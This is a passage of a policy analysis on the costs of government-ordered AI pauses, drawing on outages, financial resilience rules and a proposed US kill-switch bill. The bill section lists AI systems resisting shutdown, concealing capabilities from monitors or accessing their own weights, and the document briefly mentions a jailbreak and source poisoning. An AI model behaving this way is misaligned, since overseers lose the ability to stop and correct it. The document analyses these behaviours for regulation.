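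Amazon and Microsoft each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer who switches from Claude to ChatGPT may still depend on Amazon's data centres, and one who switches from Claude to Gemini may still depend on Google's. An outage at a shared supplier need not take down both providers, because each rents from several companies and each cloud company divides its data centres into regions meant to fail separately. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that a networking fault caused errors in two Claude models in March 2026, and that Anthropic fixed it by moving the work to healthy machines. This fix works only if there are enough spare machines elsewhere.

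Many customers buy a model from a cloud company as part of a larger contract. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the model's developer may lack operational control over the machines in these cases. In June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off the customers who used Fable through Amazon.

The rental contracts also give AI providers a financial reason to resist a pause. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists Anthropic's minimum spending commitments: $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Spread evenly, that comes to about $34 billion a year, or $93 million a day. Anthropic can leave a contract if the cloud company fails to fix a serious breach, and it can cancel Microsoft capacity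 that never arrives. Neither Sean nor AIStockWire mentions a way out if a government orders a pause, although the contracts may contain one.

If they don't, a long pause in inference would leave Anthropic paying for idle chips after most of its income had stopped. It could survive for a while, since it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A pause in training alone would cost it much less, because it could use the same chips to serve customers.

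### How one failure spreads

Researchers who study power grids, railways and water systems have asked for decades how a failure in one system reaches the others. The usual starting point is *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), in which Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguish four types of dependence:

- **Physical:** one system needs a material output of another, as a data centre needs electricity.
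- **Cyber:** one system needs information that another sends it, as a hospital's scheduling software needs answers from a model.
- **Geographic:** a local event can damage several systems because they are close together. A flood could hit two cloud companies' data centres in the same county.
- **Logical:** the link runs through something else, usually a human decision, a law or a market.

A pause ordered by a government spreads through logical dependence. On 12 June, users in Seoul lost access to Fable because of a letter from Washington, although every machine that ran the model was working. A map of only cables and power lines would not have shown that link.

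*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, argues that organisations with no physical connection can fail in the same way because they share a model, cloud company or source of updates. In one example, an AI assistant for grid operators draws on manuals and incident tickets. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which makes the fault harder to contain. The review also warns that management cannot plan for the loss of AI tools that staff use without telling anyone.

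The inoperability input-output model puts numbers on such chains. Haimes and Jiang introduced it in 2001 by adapting the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. It has one equation:

q = Aq + c

Here q lists the share of normal function that each sector has lost, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (fully stopped). Each entry in the table A gives the loss one sector suffers when another stops completely. The initial shock, c, is also a share of function here, although the same letter stands for the daily cost in the threshold for stopping a model.

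Take an invented country with three sectors. A government stops the AI service fully, so its loss is 1. Payments depend on AI by 0.4. Hospitals depend on AI by 0.2 and on payments by 0.1. The losses are then:

- Payments: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, or 40%
- Hospitals: 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%

The hospitals lose 20 points directly and another four because the payment system is struggling. Suppose that one or both sectors now prepare fallbacks that halve their direct dependence on AI:

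| Who halves their dependence on AI | Payments lose | Hospitals lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 24% |
| Hospitals only | 40% | 14% |
| Payment firms only | 20% | 22% |
| Both | 20% | 12% |

Hospitals gain most from their own preparation, but they also gain two points from fallbacks that payment firms pay for. Payment firms have no commercial reason to count that benefit, so they will probably spend less on fallbacks than would be best for the country as a whole.

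The model has serious limits. It treats losses as proportional, so an AI service at half capacity does half the damage of a full outage, whereas a real hospital may cope well up to some point and then suddenly stop coping. It treats A as fixed, although people improvise when a service goes down. It also doesn't show which functions are lost, so a hospital that has lost 24% of its function might have lost only its paperwork or might have lost its emergency department.

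The hardest part is filling in A. Economists usually estimate it from what industries buy from each other, but spending is a poor guide to dependence on AI. Federal agencies could get Claude or ChatGPT for $1, and some may have depended heavily on these tools.

The basic equation also has no time in it. Later versions add a rate k at which each sector moves towards its eventual loss:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + k × [Aq(t) + c − q(t)]

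If k for payments in the invented country is 0.25 a day, the loss is 10% after one day, 27% after four days and 39% after two weeks. A loss that grows like this would fit a service that can draw on reserves or postpone work for a while. Where staff find workarounds, the loss would shrink over time instead. The difference matters a great deal for a pause, but past outages are only partial evidence because most of them ended within a day.

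### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a faulty update to the file the software uses to identify attacks. According to the company's analysis, the new file referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

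CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025), the failure halted air travel and paralysed banks and other businesses around the world. In England, many family doctors lost access to their appointment and record system and went back to paper. Emergency call centres in several American states also had trouble.

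The best data on the CrowdStrike outage's effects come from hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) found from internet scans of 2,232 American hospitals that 759 had lost at least one online service on the day of the outage. They classified 239 of the lost services, such as access to records, as directly affecting patients. More than half of all the lost services came back within six hours, while about 8% took longer than two days. CrowdStrike disputed the findings because the scans could not confirm that every affected hospital used its software.

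Recovery was slow because a computer that could not start could not download the corrected file. Staff had to go to many of the machines, start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. CrowdStrike said about 97% of the machines were running again by 25 July, six days after the outage began.

The same shock also cost similar companies very different amounts. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Other large American airlines recovered much sooner. Delta's crew-scheduling system had fallen so far behind that it could not match crews with aircraft even after the computers were working. Delta's T (the time until work resumes) was therefore several times longer than its competitors', and the difference seems to have come from its own systems.

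### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon's outage lasted 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 p.m. the next day. It began in the company's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the outage to the automatic system that updates DynamoDB's internet address.

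One program in that system writes plans that list which machines should answer requests. Three copies of a second program independently put the newest plan into effect, so that the system keeps working if one copy fails. That night, this safeguard helped cause a different kind of failure. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was new before it started, but by the time it finished, the plan was badly out of date, and it overwrote a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing away old plans, then deleted the plan that had become active. This left DynamoDB's address record empty, and the software could not repair it.

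Engineers restored the address by hand at 2:25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes. Restarting everything that had depended on it took the other 12 hours, more than 80% of the outage. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connections to them and tried to restore them all at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and the system kept queuing them again until it was making no progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system selectively, which succeeded just over an hour later. Then a backlog of network settings built up, and automatic health checks removed working machines because their settings had not yet arrived. Some customers of one data service waited until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October for it to recover.

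Preparation helped customers, but only partly. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use them. But some people outside Virginia could not sign in, because part of the sign-in system depended on that region. Amazon's support site switched to another region as designed, but then locked out legitimate users because a connected system was sending it wrong information about their accounts.

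In Britain, the outage affected the Home Office, the driver licensing agency, the benefits department and the tax authority, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025). Nine days after the outage, he said its cost was not yet known. According to another government answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Digital Service*, it would take some time to understand the full effect on departments. If a government needs weeks to find out which of its services an outage has hit, it could hardly estimate the cost of a pause quickly.

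Computer Weekly reported that Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company that competes with Amazon, asked why so many critical institutions depended on a data centre on the American east coast. The question is fair, despite his commercial interest. Britain was then still setting up its supervision of cloud suppliers to the financial sector.

### Outages at AI providers in 2026

OpenAI had four disruptions in four days in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). The longest with a published explanation lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, when some users got errors from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models.

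OpenAI attributed the outage to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service had begun to recover by 11:16 a.m. Then the supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic caused a second wave of disruption, perhaps because they misclassified returning users' traffic as an attack. As in Amazon's case, part of the damage came from the recovery. BTW Media reported while the incident was still open that OpenAI's status page listed 12 affected components of its developer service, two of ChatGPT and four of Codex. At that point, OpenAI had not named the supplier or said how many customers had lost service.

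The outage of 25 July was shorter, at about 85 minutes in two periods, and had an internal cause. OpenAI wrote that an incompatible configuration update had disrupted a service that handles sign-in and other basic functions for all three products. An organisation that uses ChatGPT and keeps OpenAI's developer service as a fallback would have lost both. It needs a fallback from a different provider and, as the 23 July outage showed, should also check whose network that provider uses.

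No public service seems to have reported serious harm from these failures. This could mean that essential work does not yet depend on OpenAI, or that partial errors lasting a few hours are easy to wait out. Some harm may also go unreported, because companies rarely announce that their own service failed because a supplier's did. Even for the best-documented AI outage of 2026, there are detailed accounts of the engineering fault but almost nothing on what users lost.

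### Whether staff can still do the work

Outage records show how long a service was down but not how well people worked without it. The main evidence on lost skills is still the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), and the drop in performance it found has several possible explanations.

The four centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor used it. The main comparison covered only examinations done without AI, 795 from before the change and 648 from after it. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

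Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the software may become less attentive without it. But the centres were also much busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 examinations (734 of them with AI), compared with 795 in the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths even if they had lost no skill.

When using AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software arrived, even though such software usually raises detection. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain much of the apparent loss of skill, or the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software only partly made up for it. The study does not show which explanation is right. It also did not follow the doctors through a long period without AI, so it does not show whether their old performance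 would have returned after a week.

Even if lost skill explains the whole drop, the doctors still found almost four fifths as many patients with adenomas as before. That loss would harm the patients they missed and increase the daily harm from a pause, but the clinics could keep working. The larger trial described earlier found no significant change in unaided detection, so a loss on this scale is far from established. The 19 Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but someone who trains with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, in which case a pause could not restore it.

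### How an ordered pause differs from an outage

Outages come without warning, but a government can announce the date of an AI pause in advance and let users finish urgent work first. It can also stage the pause, stopping office tools on the first day and hospital systems only when their fallbacks are running. It could stage the restart too, which Amazon's experience suggests would be wise. During that recovery, Amazon's engineers held back background jobs so that requests that people were waiting on could go first. But warning also helps anyone who is misusing the model. In a real emergency there may be no time to give any, and Anthropic's customers received none in June.

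A cloud outage also stops much more than AI. The British departments that lost Amazon's services lost databases and sign-in systems as well as any models that ran there. During a pause in the use of AI, databases, sign-in systems, email and older software would keep working. A large cloud outage may therefore do considerably more harm than the first day of a pause would.

After the first day, a pause starts to become harder to cope with than an outage. People wait out a failure of a few hours because they expect the service back, and they catch up afterwards. A pause might last for weeks, and a hospital cannot put off admissions for that long. Users of a paused model also don't know when it will return, because that depends on officials and negotiations rather than on a repair. They have to decide whether to pay for an alternative without knowing whether they will need it for three days or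 three months.

An outage also usually leaves rival services working. On 23 July, an OpenAI customer could switch to Claude or Gemini if it had an account. A government that stopped every comparable model would remove those alternatives, and none of the outages described here created that situation.

Whether a stop is worth ordering depends heavily on how long it lasts. In the invented country, stopping costs $1 billion a day and the potential disaster would cost $50 billion. A stop as long as Amazon's outage would cost about $0.6 billion, so the government should order it if it put the chance of real danger above 1.2%. A 30-day pause with no working fallback would cost $30 billion, which would raise the threshold to 60%. A ministry that got through an afternoon without ChatGPT has learned something about handling a short stop, but very little about handling a 30-day pause.

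## Financial rules for losing a critical supplier

Financial regulators have spent years writing rules to help banks survive the loss of a technology supplier, because customers still need to make payments and other banks still expect the money. The regulators had mostly cloud computing and ordinary software in mind, but banks buy AI in much the same way, so the rules show in some detail what preparing to lose an AI model involves.

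### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies, and it treats any outside company that sells them cloud computing, software or data analytics as a technology supplier, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. An AI provider whose model a bank uses over the internet would fit that description.

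Each financial firm has to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support a critical or important function, the register must also list the subcontractors that help provide them. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon for such a function should therefore have both Amazon and Anthropic in its register. The US Air Force's contractors had no such record in July and had to search their systems for Claude.

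In the register, the firm also rates how hard each of these important services would be to replace, from easy to impossible. It states whether it could bring the work back in-house, what would happen if the service stopped, and whether it has found an alternative. Before signing a new contract, the firm must consider whether the contract would make it rely too heavily on one supplier or on several closely connected ones.

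For critical or important functions, the firm then writes an exit plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own business. The plan has to cover the supplier failing, its service getting worse, and the contract ending normally. It identifies alternatives and explains how the firm would move its data and work to them. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps serving the customer. That clause is useful in a commercial dispute but not against a government order. After Lutnick's letter in June, Anthropic could not lawfully have kept Fable running for a European bank, even if their contract required it.

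Firms must test their continuity plans for critical functions at least once a year. The most important firms also undergo a simulated cyberattack at least every three years. DORA is vaguer about exit plans, which firms must test "sufficiently" and review periodically. Exit-plan tests are more relevant to a pause, because a bank that can repel a cyberattack may still not know how to work without its AI model.

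The last step is direct oversight of critical third parties, the suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. The three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, choose these suppliers. They start from the data in firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

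Designated suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the European authorities' staff for this work at about 30, though national regulators also contribute people. The European authorities can recommend that a supplier make changes but cannot order it to. If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover.

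### Which suppliers the EU has designated

The authorities published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Google and Microsoft both sell access to AI models, but the authorities did not single them out for that.

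The list may understate how much banks now rely on AI developers, because it is based on contracts that firms reported in early 2025. Morgan Lewis' *EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) notes that some unlisted suppliers arguably meet the criteria, and that an outage on the day the list was published showed how much firms depend on companies further down the supply chain. Suppliers left off the list can volunteer for oversight.

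### Impact tolerances and critical third parties in the UK

British rules focus more on the result than on the process. Since March 2025, banks, insurers and other large firms have had to keep disruption to each important service within an impact tolerance, the longest a disruption can last before the harm becomes intolerable. A firm sets its own tolerances and tests whether it could stay within them in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

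The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole system, has set a separate tolerance for payments. It revised that tolerance after a 2022 exercise in which firms modelled what would happen if corrupted data disrupted a payment scheme. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the exercise showed that firms need ways to limit the harm from a late payment, such as giving the customer credit, as well as another way to send the money. Similarly, a bank that loses access to its AI model may be able to protect its customers before it can replace the model.

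A separate regime covers suppliers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate critical third parties after consulting the regulators and the suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government announces first CTP designations*, 2026). The first four were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury expects to add others over time (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026), but these four seem to be the only ones so far.

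A designated supplier must map what its most important financial services depend on, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, run tests and report serious incidents. It must also prepare for an orderly end to the service, whatever the reason. This duty would help in a government-ordered pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not have it because the Treasury has not designated them. If a bank buys a model through one of the four cloud companies, the duty applies only if disruption to that service could threaten financial stability.

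The regulators can demand information from a supplier, investigate it, and direct it to take or stop a particular action. If it breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly or restrict its sales to financial firms, but they cannot fine it. Stopping Amazon from serving British banks would be so disruptive that the regulators would probably never do it, which means they will have to rely mostly on directions and public criticism.

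### What regulators have found about reliance on AI

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms for a report published in October 2026. The table compares the results with those of their previous survey. The new results come from DIGIT's summary in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and the earlier cloud figure comes from *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

| Finding | 2024 | 2026 |
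|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| "Highly material" AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Top three companies' share of reported cloud relationships (including other computing in 2026) | 73% | 79% |

In 2024, outside suppliers were about as common among firms' most important AI systems as among all their AI systems, but by 2026 they were clearly more common among the important ones. Different firms answered the two surveys, so some of the change may not be real, but a rise from 35% to 53% is large. The cloud figures are less informative because they count relationships rather than how much work depends on each one, and they leave out who makes the models. In 2024, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of reported model relationships.

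The same survey suggests that banks do not yet need AI to move money. Of the 105 firms that answered its detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as initiating payments or executing trades. If regulators ordered them to stop using agents today, the firms would lose a lot of help with coding, research and office work, but most could presumably still make payments.

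Regulators elsewhere have less information. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, found that its members' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage (FSB, 2025). Dependence on outside suppliers was one of the hardest things to track, because authorities lacked data and AI systems are opaque. The FSB also warned that generative AI could create critical dependencies on suppliers, according to Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up*.

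In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The MPs found that the Bank of England and the FCA ran no AI-specific stress tests, and that the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties, although the regime for doing so had existed for over a year. They wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. The Treasury had little excuse for waiting, since Amazon and Google had both told the MPs that they expected to come under the regime, and Google said it was ready (Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026)).

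In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism and wrote that the Bank was already working actively on the subject. The MPs had asked for cloud companies and specialist AI developers to be designated, and the July designations included cloud companies but no specialist AI developers.

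The Bank of England's warnings became more specific in the July edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee described how a supplier's "precautionary shutdown" of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. It also said that firms might come to rely on a few frontier AI providers to find and fix flaws in their software. A pause on those providers' models would then weaken banks' defences. The committee finalised this analysis on 26 June, while British users were still locked out of Anthropic's two newest models.

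European Central Bank researchers reported in November that firms using the same AI technology can face the same risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If a provider withdrew a model that one bank used to detect fraud and another used to assess loans, both banks would lose it on the same day.

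### Stress tests

In April 2026 the Bank launched the closest thing yet to a rehearsal, a test of how the financial system would cope with disruption at a cloud company and other suppliers. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank plans to publish the main findings in summer 2027.

The Bank will add threats from frontier AI to its 2027 test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Authorities will also rehearse how they would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once. These plans partly answer the MPs, but they seem to treat AI mainly as something that helps attackers. A bank could do well in such a test while relying on a language model throughout its response, so the test would show whether it could survive an AI pause only if the Bank took the model away.

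### An exit plan for fraud screening

Suppose a hypothetical British bank handles a million payments a day. Simple automatic rules flag 10,000 of them as suspicious. A language model from an outside provider reads each flagged customer's payment history and messages, and clears 9,000. Fifty investigators check the remaining 1,000, or 20 each. Under the bank's impact tolerance, no legitimate payment should wait longer than a day.

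At midnight the provider withdraws the model. The investigators now face 10,000 alerts and can check only 1,000. If the bank holds every flagged payment until someone checks it, 9,000 are still waiting at the end of the first day, and the bank breaches its tolerance on the second. If it releases them all unchecked, the fraudulent payments go through with the rest.

With a good exit plan, the bank would do roughly the following:

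1. **Find the model.** Staff look in the register to see which functions use it, including any fraud software from other companies that contains it.
2. **Cut the number of alerts.** The bank adjusts its rules so that they flag only the 3,000 riskiest payments.
3. **Bring in reserves.** A hundred employees from other departments, whom the bank has already trained, join the investigators. Together the 150 can check 3,000 payments a day, so the bank stays within its tolerance.
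4. **Switch.** Engineers run a second provider's model on old alerts whose outcomes they know, correct its settings and gradually give it live work.

The plan keeps payments moving, but some fraud still gets through. Suppose 500 of the original 10,000 alerts were real fraud, and the riskiest 3,000 alerts include 400 of those frauds. If the normal system would have caught all 500, the bank now misses 100 frauds a day. At £2,000 each, they cost £200,000 a day. A bank that has already tested the second model and signed a contract for it might switch in five days and lose £1 million. A bank that has to start from nothing and takes 60 days loses £12 million. Sixty days is plausible, since the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude after 101 days.

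The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asks firms to plan separately for a "stressed exit", such as a supplier's sudden collapse, and for an orderly move. In an orderly move, the old model would keep clearing alerts while engineers tested the new one, so this bank would not need steps 2 and 3.

### The cost of a second supplier

Banks have long complained that duplicate cloud suppliers are expensive to maintain, and the complaint applies equally to AI. Staff must test every new version of both models, keep two sets of security approvals up to date, and adjust prompts that work on only one model. Much of this spending is wasted if both models share a fault.

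The example of the invented bank shows that this objection is reasonable. Keeping the second model ready would save the bank £11 million if the first were suddenly withdrawn. If that costs £2 million a year, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a sudden withdrawal in a given year is above about 18%. Few banks would estimate the chance to be that high, even after June. The possibility of a shared fault also lowers the expected saving.

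Regulators reply that the rules do not require a duplicate. Under DORA, using several suppliers is optional and there is no limit on how much a bank may rely on one, but firms must weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The Prudential Regulation Authority has no preferred method of exit, so long as the important service continues. The invented bank could satisfy the Authority with steps 2 and 3, which would cost much less than a duplicate. Training 100 reserves for two days a year, at £250 a day each, would cost £50,000. Trained people are also unlikely to fail for the same reason as a model.

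This answers the complaint about cost well, but it leaves each bank to compare its own costs with its own losses. Banks would then probably prepare less than is best for the country, like the payment firms in the three-sector example. Regulators can correct for this by requiring more preparation than a bank would choose for itself, or by spreading the cost. The July report raises the possibility of more cooperation on recovery across the industry, and of a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service. Several banks could share such a facility, though it would then be another system they all depend on.

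In November 2026 techUK, a trade association for technology companies, published a paper on how greater competition in AI and cloud computing could help financial services grow (Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026)). More competition would make switching suppliers cheaper, but it would not by itself make a bank pay to keep a second supplier ready.

### A stop that covers every comparable model

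The British rules could cover a government-ordered stop of all comparable models, because an impact tolerance applies whatever caused the disruption. Large banks therefore already have something close to the minimum-service duty that Perez proposed for them. But a bank only has to plan for severe and plausible scenarios, which it mostly chooses itself. After June, the overnight loss of one provider is clearly plausible. A bank might still dismiss the loss of all of them as too unlikely, and the rules don't mention that scenario.

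DORA fits less well because its exit plans move a bank's work to another supplier or to the bank's own computers, and an order covering all comparable models would stop a replacement model in either place.

In the fraud example, a pause would remove step 4. The hundred reserves would have to keep checking payments for as long as the pause lasted, while their own departments also tried to manage without AI. Every other bank would be looking for temporary investigators in the same week. The July report describes a similar problem in a severe cyberattack, when suppliers may be unable to help all their customers at once. A bank's plan can look sound and still rely on people or services that other banks also need.

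Regulators could close much of this gap without new legislation. They could ask every large bank to show how it would stay within its impact tolerances for 30 days without any generative AI. The answers would also help a government roughly estimate the daily cost (c) and length (T) of the interruption before deciding on a pause.

DORA already gives financial regulators a limited power to stop the use of a supplier. If a designated supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend its service. They must first consider whether the suspension would endanger the banks' operations, and they must give the banks enough time to carry out their exit plans. These conditions are sensible, but they give regulators a legal reason to wait when banks have poor exit plans.

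## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

When financial regulators suspend a supplier under DORA, they order banks to stop using it, but the supplier's systems keep running. A government that thinks a model is dangerous would usually prefer to shut down the model itself. The US Commerce Department used export controls to do this in June 2026, and a bill that reached Congress the following month would create a specific power to order such shutdowns. British MPs had already proposed a shutdown power for data centres, and the European Commission gained one for models in August.

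### Which companies the US bill covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

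The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, offers it to others over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet these conditions, which makes the law easier to enforce. A firm that sells a product built on someone else's model could be covered, but a hospital that uses Claude for its own work could not, because it does not offer the model to anyone else.

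The revenue test is ambiguous, because "from such technology" could refer to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. If it applies to each model, Fable 5 would have been outside the law on 12 June, since it had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing in 2025. If it applies to a company's combined revenue from large models, Anthropic would probably have qualified. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards, and could clarify the test then.

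### What a provider would have to be able to do

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to write a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

This requires little new for models that a provider runs itself. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide in under five hours in June. The rule would be harder to meet for copies that other people run. If it applied to the copies of Claude that the Pentagon runs itself, Anthropic would have to build a remote switch for them, and the Pentagon was already afraid that Anthropic had one. Developers of open-weight models could not comply for copies that others have downloaded. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights, but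 the bill does not settle either problem.

Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. That is quick enough for an investigation but far too slow for an emergency, so the government would still rely on companies to report sooner than required.

### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

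- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by removing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

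None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or other structured testing.

Two of the four concern concealment and unintended goals, so the Secretary could act against a rogue agent before it hurt anyone. The bill is less suited to misuse by people. A model that helps a criminal attack a power grid conceals nothing and does what its user asked. The government could argue that the developer never intended that goal, but all the bill's examples involve systems acting against instructions. If that argument failed, the government would have to wait for the deaths or the $100 million of damage. The June order would have been especially hard to justify under this bill, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable and had harmed nobody, but Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to that case.

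Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would then preserve the model's weights and its operating records and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order affected them. It would also confirm that it had complied, and CISA would verify this.

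A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days. This is more procedural protection than Anthropic received in June, although the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in September. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

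The order would go to the company where the incident happened. If every comparable model shared a fault, the Secretary would need a separate covered incident at each provider, so the bill does not provide for stopping them all at once. It also does not provide for halting the training of new models.

Companies that broke the rules could face civil fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. A provider with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 15% of its daily revenue. If stopping meant losing most of its customers, the company might find it cheaper to pay. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order requiring the company to comply, which is a stronger threat than the fines. The bill contains no criminal penalties like those that backed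 up the June letter.

### Two clauses about dependence

While writing its rule, CISA would have to consider a set of graduated measures, which the bill calls a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The measures include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving an operation that depends on it to "a backup system or an earlier version". CISA would also have to consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

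Switching to the previous model could make a shutdown much less costly. If that model can do four fifths of the work in the hypothetical dependent country, the daily cost falls from $1 billion to $200 million and the threshold for stopping falls from 40% to 8%. Most of Fable's users made a similar switch to Opus 4.8 in June, without any law requiring it. But the previous model is useless as a backup if it has the same fault, which is quite likely when one company built both in similar ways.

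Both clauses are weak. CISA would have to consider the graduated measures but could decide not to require them. The emergency power does not mention critical infrastructure either. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm that stopping the model would cause.

This omission makes it easier to give an order, because the Secretary would not have the legal reason to wait that DORA gives financial regulators. But a cautious Secretary would still worry about hospitals, and a reckless one might not find out which hospitals had lost their triage system until afterwards.

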